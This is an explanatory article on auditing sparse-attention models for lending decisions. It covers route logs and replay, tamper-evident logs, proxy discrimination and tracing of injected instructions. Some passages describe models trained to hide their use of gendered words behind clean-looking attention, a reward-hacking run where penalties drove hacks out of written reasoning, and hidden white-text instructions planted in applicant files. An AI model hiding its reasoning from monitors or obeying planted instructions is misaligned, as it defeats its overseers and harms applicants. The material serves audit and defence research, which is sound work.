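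A 2026 replication on models trained on simple English stories confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that the circuits look understandable. It also found that the search for circuits can produce ones that misrepresent the model. In one test, the target was a circuit that follows a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", a rule that makes no sense in the test sentences. The search still found one with over 95% accuracy and about 30 components, compared with about 10 for a circuit that chooses between "he" and "she".

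It also found that, in the full model, an attention head at the last position attended strongly to the name that determined the pronoun. In the extracted circuit, the same head attended equally to every position, yet the circuit still gave the right answer because the only values left in it were ones that respond to names. Someone who studied only the circuit would therefore misunderstand how the full model routes information.

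Some circuits also failed on sentences that the full model handled correctly. The search used sentences that mention a man and a woman, in which the pronoun has to match the first name. A circuit can get these right by reading the first name or by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second. On sentences with two names of the same sex, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, while many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits were using the second name, a method the model can't have been relying on.

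The replication mostly froze components at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. This produced smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. Its author blames the circuit search and leaves open whether sparse weights themselves make models easier to understand. In response, another researcher reported similar problems with other methods. He or she proposed removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused components, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient way of switching off the rest.

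Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained short rules for single weights while the rest of the model kept running, so the rules don't depend on the search. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions had a reliable rule. For example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

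This criticism applies when an auditor's software reduces millions of open connections to a readable few and checks only that those few reproduce the decision. The reduced version could then show the income reaching the answer by a path the model didn't use. A raw route log isn't open to this criticism because it records a run of the complete model.

### What each side can still claim

Critics can still argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who presents attention as the reason for a decision. Sparse attention has not removed that burden, because a model can attend to an input without using the information it receives from it. Developers may also benefit from a misleading record, and Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to produce deceptive attention.

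The defenders can still claim that trained attention is far from arbitrary, and that a contributing reason can be useful even if it isn't the only one. An applicant who learns that heavy debts counted against the application can act on that, even if the payment history alone would have led to the same result.

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a possible middle position. If many different sets of attention weights give the same prediction, it is false that different weights would have changed it. But attention could still support a faithful explanation if weights that differ only slightly are treated as one explanation and clearly different groups of weights lead to different predictions. Whether they do has to be tested for each model and task. The paper cites evidence that, in several language tasks, sizeable changes in the weights often left predictions unchanged.

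Neither side in the 2019 dispute tried to show that an input had no effect at all, as the lender's ban on using the first name requires. If a path from an input to the decision is open, the auditor still has to change the connection or the input and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes.

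## Testing a route log by replaying the run

An auditor can test whether an open path mattered with route replay, which means running the model again with the logged connections, then with altered ones, and comparing the answers. The 2019 experiments altered only one attention layer, but route replay can open and close connections in every layer.

The auditor starts with an identical replay, using the same input and the same connections. If the answer differs, the log is wrong or incomplete, or the software has changed, and later comparisons will be unreliable. If the answer is the same, the auditor closes the connections to one block of the input, or opens connections to a block the model skipped, and measures how far the answer moves. The usual measure is the answer margin:

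$$M(x,r)=\log p(y_P\mid x,r)-\log p(y_G\mid x,r)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $r$ is the route (the set of open connections), $y_G$ is the right answer and $y_P$ is a particular wrong one. For a loan, $y_G$ could be "approve" and $y_P$ "deny". If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "deny" 0.3, the margin is $\ln(0.3/0.6)=-0.69$. Replacing the bank letter with filler swaps the probabilities, which raises the margin by 1.39 to $+0.69$ and changes the decision to "deny".

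If the auditor changes the input instead, the result depends on whether the model may choose a new route. Let $r(x)$ be the route the model chooses for input $x$, and let $x'$ be the altered input. The total change in the margin has two parts:

$$M(x',r(x'))-M(x,r(x))=\underbrace{M(x',r(x))-M(x,r(x))}_{\text{old route kept}}+\underbrace{M(x',r(x'))-M(x',r(x))}_{\text{new route chosen}}$$

Suppose the selector passes on income for men and debts for women. If the auditor changes a woman's sex marker to "M" but keeps the logged route, the predictor still receives her debts and still denies the loan. The measured effect of sex with the route fixed is zero, so her sex seems irrelevant. The denial becomes an approval only in a second replay, where the selector chooses again and passes on her income.

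### Forcing the wrong evidence

*Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replays routes in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The software divides the prompt into blocks of 128 tokens and discards a quarter or half of the blocks. The models look up the value stored under a key in a long text or judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim. Each test uses 58 to 100 questions that the model normally answers correctly.

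Identical replay did not change the answer in any run. This check is fairly coarse because a wrong route can also leave the answer unchanged. An auditor should therefore compare the probabilities too.

Ren and colleagues then forced each model to read the evidence for a wrong answer in one run and for the right answer in another. The table gives the difference in margin between the two runs. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

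| Model | Look-up, 25% discarded | Look-up, 50% discarded | Claims, 25% discarded | Claims, 50% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005* | 0.068 | 0.638 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.022 | 0.074 | −0.136* | −0.079* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.112 | 0.128 | 1.550 | 1.827 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.087 | 0.047 | 2.078 | 1.635 |

The wrong evidence clearly raised the wrong-answer margin in 13 of the 16 cells and clearly lowered it in none. The largest effect, 2.078, multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by about eight, and the smallest of the 13 raises those odds by about 2%. A higher margin doesn't necessarily mean a different answer, though Ren and colleagues describe these results as changed decisions.

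### Subtracting the effect in the dense model

Misleading text can also sway a dense model. To isolate the effect of sparse routing, Ren and colleagues put three cards of 128 tokens into each prompt. The cards contain the same filler except for one token in the middle, which is the label of the right answer in one card, the label of a wrong answer in another, and more filler in the third. Because a model may favour certain positions, they run each prompt with the cards in all six orders. They also rotate the labels among the answers so that a preference for one label cancels out.

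The software first records which blocks the model selects. If there are $K$ of them, it builds a core of $K-1$ blocks that contains the instructions, the question and filler, but none of the cards. It then adds one card and runs the model with that forced route. Every forced route therefore has the same number of blocks, and any two differ only in the card. The effect of the wrong label in the sparse model is

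$$H_{\text{sparse}}=M_P-M_B$$

where $M_P$ is the margin with the wrong-answer card and $M_B$ is the margin with the filler card. The dense model can read all the cards, so Ren and colleagues replaced the wrong label with filler and used the resulting difference in margin as $H_{\text{dense}}$. They then calculated

$$\Delta=H_{\text{sparse}}-H_{\text{dense}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the wrong label has more influence under sparse routing than in the dense model.

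| Model and task | 25% discarded | 50% discarded | 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, look-up | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B, claims | +0.19 | +0.08* | −0.08* |
| Llama-3.1-8B, look-up | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claims | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

The paper's introduction and analysis both state first that every cell moves towards a more positive $\Delta$ as compression rises, but later that only three of the four do. The figures support the second claim. The paper also counts two sign reversals, but only Qwen3-8B's on the look-up task is clear. The final estimate for the other, on the claims task, could easily be zero.

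Before the experiment, Ren and colleagues planned three tests for a uniform effect across models and tasks. None detected one ($p$ = 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541). They attribute this to positive and negative effects cancelling out, but that may be only part of the explanation, since the eight estimates at 25% and 50% average about −0.29. If the tests were designed to detect only an increase, they would have missed an average decrease. Ren and colleagues analysed separate cells afterwards and label those analyses exploratory.

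Ren and colleagues suggest that two processes oppose each other. The selector chose blocks containing a label 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 47% to 67% for the filler card, and it chose right and wrong labels equally often. Selected blocks may gain influence, but discarding the others removes indirect paths by which information reached the answer. Average accuracy can stay level if some evidence gains influence and other evidence loses it. The researchers infer this from effects of opposite sign, not from a measurement of accuracy. A lender's sparse model could therefore match the dense one on average and still decide some applications on different evidence.

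Sparse routing did not generally make the models easier to mislead. When the cards contained real evidence instead of single labels, all eight estimates of $\Delta$ were negative, though each came from only 16 questions. In another test, when the software deleted individual tokens from the model's memory, misleading passages misled it less often in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 16 percentage points.

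### Cutting off a block completely

Ren and colleagues also isolated a card in the dense Qwen3-8B, so that it and the other blocks could not read each other. Without this isolation, the wrong label had moved the margin by 4.48 logits, enough to multiply the odds by about 88. With the card isolated, the effect was below 0.0001 logits in all 1,536 runs.

This result follows from the layer-by-layer proof for any label, because the mask is fixed and no path leads out of the card. So the experiment mainly confirms that the software closed the connections without a detectable leak through the softmax.

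Ren and colleagues cite a shrinking effect as evidence that losing connections weakens a signal. The effect falls from 4.48 in the dense model to 4.09 with a quarter of the blocks discarded, and to zero in isolation. The drop to zero was inevitable, and the first drop is small. The paper also gives $\Delta$ for the first drop as −0.31, although 4.09 minus 4.48 is −0.39.

In these experiments, the selector limits only what the last position reads, so the content of a card it leaves out could still reach the answer through other positions.

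### What a replayable log must store

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists what a verifier needs to repeat a run: the model's architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The log must also record the exact input tokens, including the lender's own instructions, and the software version.

A replay may still differ from the original run, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(1+10^8)-10^8$ gives 0, while $1+(10^8-10^8)$ gives 1. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs, although the model always chose its most likely next token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't prevent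 this because it fixes only the random draws.

Rounding matters more when a model selects its route, because two nearly tied candidates can swap places. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured these swaps in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small networks. They ran the same texts through two programs with the same weights. For 94% of tokens, the programs chose a different network in at least one layer. When they recorded one program's choices and forced the other to use them, the difference between the programs' predictions fell by half, to nearly the level of a dense model. Top-k attention, which selects input positions instead of networks, has the same weakness. The lender should therefore store the route itself instead of relying on a later run to reproduce it.

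For random gates, the log should include the seed as well as the draws, so that the auditor can check that the lender didn't pick the draws. But if the lender chooses the seed, it can rerun an application until it gets the decision it wants and log only that run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving a model's output, derives the seed partly from a number that the client supplies.

The size of the log depends on the model's design. A gated model with about nine million open connections for the loan file would need roughly 20 megabytes per decision, at two bytes per position number. A model that uses top-k selection to pick 2,048 positions for each token in a 128,000-token text would need about one gigabyte per layer, at four bytes per entry.

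*HyScale* (2026) describes a training shortcut that keeps only the selected positions and recomputes only their scores. Replaying a run this way takes little compute, but the replay would work with any list of positions in the log, whether or not the model selected them. To check the selection, an auditor has to score all the positions again.

### Sealing the log

The lender can make tampering detectable by hashing the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. To build a Merkle tree, the lender hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who holds the root can check one of nine million entries with about 24 further hashes. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model in advance. With each response, it sends the user a commitment to the scores behind every discrete choice, including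 the choice of expert networks. If the lender sent the root of the route log to applicants or a regulator in the same way, it could not rewrite the log after a complaint without being detected.

Sealing a log is fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a complete run of a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof by an older method. But a seal shows only that nobody changed the log afterwards, so the lender could have sealed a false one.

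Several systems therefore check random parts of the sealed record. *VeriLLM* (2025) draws the parts only after the provider has committed itself, so the provider can't prepare just those. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the record is false, $k$ independent checks find a fault with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

Random checks work well against a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model, because the swap makes much of the record false. They would rarely catch a lender that hides a single connection leading from the first name. The loan file has two billion possible connections, so 1,000 random checks would find the hidden one about once in two million audits.

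### Access and cost

To replay a run in full, the auditor needs the weights, the complete input and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have all of these. A lender that rents such a model may be unable to provide them either. Ren and colleagues write that their method needs only "behavioral access", but it also requires software that reports the selected blocks and lets the auditor make the model use others.

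Secure hardware could confirm which program ran without revealing the weights, but Song notes that the auditor would have to trust the chip's maker. A signed receipt from the provider is weaker still, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

Exact replay can slow down the original service. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server handling eleven requests at once. When one needed a reproducible result, throughput fell by 56% for all eleven. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the batch size and the shape of the computation for each deployment.

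Auditors could also tolerate small differences between the replay and the original run. Karvonen and colleagues feed the prompt and the original output together into a trusted copy of the model, which is often three to five times faster than generating the output again. With the same seed, over 98% of tokens match. They need about 300 tokens to detect heavily rounded weights reliably, so a one-word loan decision is too short. An auditor would have to combine many decisions or ask for records of the model's internal values.

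The loan file fills 16 blocks of 128 tokens, so removing each block in turn takes 16 replays. To catch redundant evidence, the auditor has to remove blocks together. Testing every pair takes another 120 replays, and testing every combination takes 65,536.

Cryptographic proofs could replace some of this access. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given reply came from it, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds, and producing it takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much processor time as serving the request.

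Solberg's Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, and proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents in computing. At that price, proving the loan decision and the 16 runs with one block removed would cost about a dollar. However, Sable's proofs can leak the weights over time, so it suits only open models. It also proves runs of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, so the lender would have to make its decisions with that version. In one test, that version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions.

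Song's system checks samples of the original computation and allows for rounding. It can't detect a provider that skips inputs with very low attention weights, because skipping them changes the result by no more than a rounding error. To show that the first name had no effect at all, an auditor would need an exact proof, or a fixed mask that keeps the name from reaching the decision.

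## Checking that protected attributes were not used

A lender that uses a fixed mask to keep the sex marker away from the decision might claim that its model does not discriminate. That could mean that the model didn't read the applicant's sex, that sex didn't affect a particular decision, or that approval rates don't differ between men and women without good reason. Each claim needs different evidence, and a route log supports some of them better than others.

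| Claim | What would prove it | What a route log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not read the attribute | No path from the attribute to the answer, under a mask that stays the same whatever the attribute is | Direct evidence, if it covers every layer |
| The attribute did not affect this decision | The same decision for every value of the attribute | Proof if the mask rules out any path, otherwise a list of paths to test |
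| Outcomes do not differ unjustifiably between groups | Approval rates for each group, and evidence that the criteria behind any gap predict repayment | The criteria to examine, but no rates |

A model can read the sex marker and ignore it. Even then, it may approve men and women at different rates. Equal approval rates also don't prove that the model ignored sex, because it could reach them by using sex in every decision, for example by requiring an income of \$50,000 from men and \$45,000 from women.

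### A permitted postcode

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. 80% of the group A applicants and 20% of the group B applicants live in the same postcode. The model approves everyone in that postcode and denies everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In the favoured postcode (approved) | 400 | 100 |
| Elsewhere (denied) | 100 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 20% |

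Group B's approval rate is a quarter of group A's, but all 1,000 route logs show the same path, from the postcode to the answer. The files don't mention group membership, so the model can't read it directly, and adding a group label that the model ignores wouldn't change any decisions. Comparing applicants within each postcode also shows no difference between the groups. Yet guessing an applicant's group from the decision alone would be right 80% of the time.

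The log can't show whether the gap is justified, because that depends on who would have repaid. If 90% of the applicants in each postcode would repay, the rule turns away 360 reliable borrowers from group B and 90 from group A without lowering the default rate. If people outside the favoured postcode default much more often, the lender has a better argument, though a court may still reject it.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a similar lending system and calls the problem "redundant encodings", Barocas and Selbst's term for cases where other data happen to reveal group membership. Some developers delete only the protected attribute, an approach called fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that redundant encodings make this ineffective. Also deleting the data that reveal group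 membership may remove information relevant to the decision.

The log is still useful here because it shows that the postcode was the only criterion. The auditor then knows to compare postcodes with group membership, whereas with a dense model they would have to consider every item in the file.

### Names, schools and phrasing

Proxies are harder to isolate in free text, where a first name, a school or a turn of phrase can reveal the same information as a labelled field. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés naming the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Four open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, but the gap shrank when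 the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was part of the cause.

Word choice can reveal gender even when nothing in a text obviously refers to it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested anonymised German résumés written by language models. Simple classifiers could still find signs of gender in a small, stable set of words. In résumés from one model, these included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). Standard lists of masculine and feminine wording showed no consistent pattern, so an auditor who relied on them could have missed these signs. Signs of ethnicity were weak. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that small models could often infer gender or country of origin from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, though the results depended on the topic.

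Dialect raises the same problem. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) suggests removing overt references to a group or rewriting the text in a standard dialect, but leaves how well these changes work to further research. It also acknowledges that there is no clear threshold for how closely a feature must track group membership to count as a proxy.

Earlier layers can also copy protected information into permitted positions. In "she works as a nurse", for example, they can copy gender information from "she" to "nurse". As in the four-position example, only a log of every layer would show this.

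An auditor can more easily miss information copied between separate runs. Some employers have one model summarise a résumé before another evaluates it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries of 1,073 résumés under names that signalled different races and genders. The names mainly affected how favourably the summaries described the candidates, rather than which facts they included, and these differences carried over into hiring decisions. If the deciding model receives only the summary, its log can't contain a path from the name to the decision, so the auditor would need the logs of both runs.

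### Training a model to look clean

A developer can also train a model to keep its attention away from forbidden words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* to test whether the model would stop using the words and whether people would notice if it didn't.

In their main experiment, models read a short biography and predicted whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the data were men. Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the link with gender by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

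$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_i \alpha_i m_i\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on word $i$, and $m_i$ is one for gendered words such as "she" or "Mr." and zero for all others. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that puts half its attention on gendered words and 0.01 for one that puts 1% there.

The table compares training with and without this penalty. The simplest model applies attention directly to separate word vectors. BERT is an early transformer, and its attention figures come from the head that attended most to gendered words.

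| Model | Accuracy without gendered words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention to gendered words | Penalised accuracy | Penalised attention to gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate word vectors | 93.8% | 96.3% | 51.4% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Recurrent network | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.7% | under 0.01% |
| BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.4% | under 0.001% |

The penalty almost eliminated attention to gendered words but barely changed accuracy. The penalised models remained 2.4 to 3.4 points more accurate than models that never received those words, which indicates that they still used the words. A second task gave clearer evidence. The models had to identify the gender of a biography's subject, and the pronouns alone determined the correct answer. The penalised recurrent network was still 100% accurate with almost no attention on the pronouns, compared with 63.3% accuracy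 when the researchers removed the pronouns.

The method didn't always work. In a task that combined film reviews with unrelated sentences, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0% when the penalty discouraged attention to the review, while BERT's stayed above 90%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies with the most-attended words highlighted. Each student judged 50 predictions for each version of the recurrent model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with penalised attention. They rated the misleading highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The sample was small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

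The models kept using gender in different ways. The recurrent network copied it into the hidden states of neighbouring words, so it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the researchers set its attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The simplest model couldn't pass information between words, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. It had compensated for the low attention by making the vectors of gendered words longer. Attention multiplies a vector by its weight, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times longer passes on as much as a weight of 1 on the original.

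A complete log of a sparse transformer would be harder to evade in these ways. A fully closed gate multiplies the vector by zero, whatever its length, and copying between positions requires open connections, which the log would include. But the model could still use sex to choose which permitted inputs to read, pass information about sex through the softmax denominator, or switch to a proxy for it.

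### Penalties on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in written reasoning. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

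In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was not part of any production model, and the model composes its written reasoning, unlike a route log.

Even so, both experiments suggest that a lender should not train a model against its own route log. If training penalises paths from the sex marker, a clean log may mean that the model stopped using sex or that it learned to use sex without opening those paths, and the lender can no longer tell which from the log. The general penalty that Draye and colleagues use is less of a concern because it applies to every connection and does not specifically reward hiding the use of one input.

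A fixed mask is safer than a penalty because it blocks the path regardless of how training turns out, while a penalty only discourages the path's use and the model may learn another path. Even with a mask, the model could still learn to use proxies, so the auditor also needs tests that the lender didn't use as training targets.

### When demographic words change the route

A demographic word may also change the route without much effect on the output. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) studied this in *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, using five mixture-of-experts models, which contain small networks called experts. Their method, FARE, compares the experts selected for neutral sentences with those selected for sentences that mention a demographic group, such as "The female doctor said that". Expert selection differed between the two kinds of sentence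 in all five models.

FARE then makes the model less likely to select the experts whose use changes most when a sentence mentions a group. To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in 1,508 pairs. A model that favored neither kind of sentence would score 50%.

| Model | Tokens sent to a different set of experts | Stereotype preference before | Stereotype preference after |
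|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 68.4% | 67.8% |
| Mixtral | 17.3% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen1.5 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 | 99.4% | 60.5% | 59.7% |

The token figures cover only the layers that FARE altered. In the initial tests, no setting brought the preference of the fifth model, DeepSeekMoE, closer to 50%, so the researchers left that model unchanged.

None of the four changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and random adjustments moved the preference by similar amounts. In Qwen3, about one in sixteen individual pairs switched direction, but the switches mostly cancelled out. One extreme adjustment lowered OLMoE's preference by 6.1 points, but it disabled 58 of the 64 experts in a layer and made the model much worse at predicting text.

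An auditor who finds that men's and women's files take different routes knows only that the model responds internally to the difference between them. Replay would show whether that difference affects the decision. Some of the routing difference in the test may be unrelated to the groups, because the demographic sentences were longer and used partly different templates. The test also measured which sentences the models assigned higher probability, and the results might differ for lending or hiring decisions.

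### Swapping the attribute

The most direct way to check that an attribute didn't affect a decision is to change the attribute and run the model again. This doesn't require a route log or access to the model's internals. For a sex marker with two possible values, one extra run is enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

Comparing only the final decisions, "approve" or "deny", can miss smaller effects of a protected attribute. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) restricts a model's reply to these two options, records the difference between the model's scores for them, and compares this difference for Black and white applicants at each level of credit score. If swapping the protected attribute shifts the model's scores without changing the decision, a similar shift could still reverse a decision where the two scores are closer.

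The wording around the file can also change the result. In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, every prompt included an instruction to avoid bias. In simple hiring tasks, this kept the racial gap in four open models below about two percentage points. Adding an employer's name, location and description of its culture raised the gap to as much as 11 points in one of them. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of six to nine points. These disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. A lender should test the exact prompt it uses, since a simpler version may hide an effect.

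Results may not carry over to a new model either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 pairs of applications and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. A lender that corrected for an older model's bias could make a newer model's bias worse.

Detecting a rare effect requires a large test. If changing the name alters one decision in 1,000, a test of 100 files will miss the effect about 90% of the time. The auditor would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

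Swapping a name can underestimate the effect of group membership if the school, postcode and phrasing still point to the original group. Changing those details as well would alter genuine evidence about the applicant. Agarwal and colleagues partly avoided this problem by changing the neighbourhood while keeping the applicant's finances the same. This tests whether the model responds to a proxy for group membership, but only if the auditor thinks to test that proxy.

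### Comparing outcomes between groups

A group outcome test compares the decisions that real applicants received across groups. It would reveal the gap in the postcode example, which swapping the protected attribute could not. The auditor needs to know or estimate each applicant's group but doesn't need to know how the model works.

Small gaps are harder to detect. With 500 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about six percentage points. The 60-point gap in the postcode example is far outside that range, but detecting a gap of three or four points would require several thousand applicants.

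Approval rates may also not show differences in how a lender treats the people it rejects. Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing the reasons for denial as well. When they instructed their mortgage models to avoid bias, the gap in approvals did not consistently shrink, and in some conditions it grew. Across the models, the instruction also widened the gap in denials marked "Other".

A group outcome test can't show which input caused a difference or whether a particular applicant was denied a loan because of that input. A route log could help by narrowing the list of inputs for the auditor to examine.

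### Editing the model's internal representation

A lender with access to the model's internals can try to remove the attribute's influence instead of only measuring it. Karvonen and Marks used examples that differed in race or gender to find the direction in which the model's internal vectors changed. They then moved every vector to a neutral point along that direction. For one attribute, the edit is

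$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)u$$

where $v$ is the model's vector at a position, $u$ is the direction associated with the attribute, with length one, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. The product $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies in that direction. If men average 3 and women average −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every applicant's vector to 1.

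Karvonen and Marks applied this edit at every position in every layer. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was a college, although they had found the direction using a separate, artificial dataset. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

This edit addresses proxies better than a mask on the first name, because it acts on what the model infers from the whole file. But it removes only the information that lies along one direction, and the model may represent the rest elsewhere. It would also have no effect on the rule in the postcode example if the model had learned to favour the postcode itself without inferring anyone's group. A name can still affect the answer after the edit, so an auditor would have to measure the remaining effect with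 swaps and group outcome tests.

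## Tracing injected instructions inside the model

A lender wants an applicant's first name to have no effect on the decision. The bank letter is a harder case because the model has to read it. The balances and payments in the letter are evidence that may rightly change the decision, but the model should not follow the instruction in white type. A route log can't separate these two effects because open paths lead from the letter to the answer whether the model used the balances or followed the hidden instruction.

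Even a path from the white sentence itself wouldn't show that the model obeyed it, since a model can process an instruction without following it, as some did in the résumé tests by Roy and colleagues. Replaying the run without the letter doesn't settle the matter either, because an approval could turn into a denial when either the instruction or good evidence is removed. Removing only the white sentence would be a better test, because it contains no evidence, but the auditor first has to find it in a file that may run to hundreds of pages.

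### Finding the text behind a bad output

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, built a tool for this search. It starts from an output that someone already believes to be wrong. The software splits the context into passages, usually of 100 words, and feeds the instruction, the passages and the finished output through a model together. For each token $i$ in the context, it averages the attention that the output tokens $Y$ give it, over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads:

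$$a_i=\frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in Y}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{ji}$$

Averaging $a_i$ over a whole passage gives a poor score. Attention within a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, where the researchers suspect the model gathers information about the sentence. The weights on the other tokens are mostly noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest values in each passage.

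Attention also disperses when several passages push towards the same output. Suppose a head reads one token from each of 50 passages. If a planted passage scores 4 and the others score 0, the planted one gets a weight of 0.53. If five planted passages all score 4, each gets only 0.17, although together they may make the attacker's answer more likely. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove a limit on the highest weight among $m$ such tokens:

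$$\alpha_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the query of the first output token, $d$ is its length, and $\lambda$ measures how much the $m$ keys differ. If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the limit is $1/m$. The limit weakens as the keys become less alike.

AttnTrace counters dispersal by repeating the scoring on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, and averaging the results. In a subset of 20 passages that includes two of the five planted ones, those two each get a weight of 0.43. The printed formula divides by 30 even if a passage appeared in fewer subsets, so a passage randomly drawn into 15 subsets will outscore an equally influential one drawn into 9.

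The main competing method was *TracLLM*, an earlier tool from the same group (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025). To find five passages, it divides the context into ten groups and measures how much each group raises the probability of the output. It keeps the five groups that raise it most, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. This requires running the model many times.

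The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of the tool's identified passages that the attacker had planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the tool identified.

| Test | Planted text | AttnTrace precision / recall | TracLLM precision / recall | AttnTrace time | TracLLM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | False information | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 8 s | 135 s |
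| MuSiQue | Instructions | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 22 s | 404 s |
| NarrativeQA | Instructions | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 44 s | 645 s |
| QMSum | Instructions | 0.99 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 19 s | 359 s |

AttnTrace's large gain in accuracy, on HotpotQA, was in tracing false information. For planted instructions, which are the lender's problem, it is much faster but only slightly more accurate. Recall is lower for planted instructions partly because each tool names exactly five passages, while about six, judging from the figures, contained some of the planted text. A simpler method, which runs the model on each passage alone, matched TracLLM's accuracy on MuSiQue in four seconds, but it can fail when an output depends on two passages together.

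AttnTrace relies on attention, whose value as an explanation is disputed, but removing the passages it identifies is an independent test of its results. When the researchers planted an instruction three times in each MuSiQue text, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified reduced the success rate to 1%.

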